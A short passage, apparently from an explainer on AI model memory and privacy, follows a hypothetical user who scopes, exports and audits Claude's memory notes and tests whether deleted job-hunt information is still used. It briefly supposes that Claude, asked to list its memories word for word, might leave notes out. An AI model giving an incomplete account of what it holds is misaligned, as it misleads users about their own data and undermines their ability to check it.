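She can limit which notes Claude uses by where she chats, but not by purpose. She could have kept her job hunt in a project with its own memory, which would have kept her marriage and her debt out of letters to recruiters. In an ordinary chat, Claude would have had all her ordinary notes available when helping with the same letters. She also cannot set a note to expire when the repayment plan ends in three years.

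To move, she asks Claude to write out its memories word for word, removes the line about her debt and saves the rest. She also downloads her account data, which includes the memory notes, and compares those notes with Claude's answer. If the answer leaves out a note, she knows she can't rely on it as a complete record.

That comparison is also the best check she has on the other six. A month later she asks Claude, in several ways, whether she was ever looking for a new job. If it cannot tell her, Claude has probably stopped using the information, though Anthropic might still have a copy. To find out whether it does, she would have to complain to her country's data protection authority and hope that it investigated.
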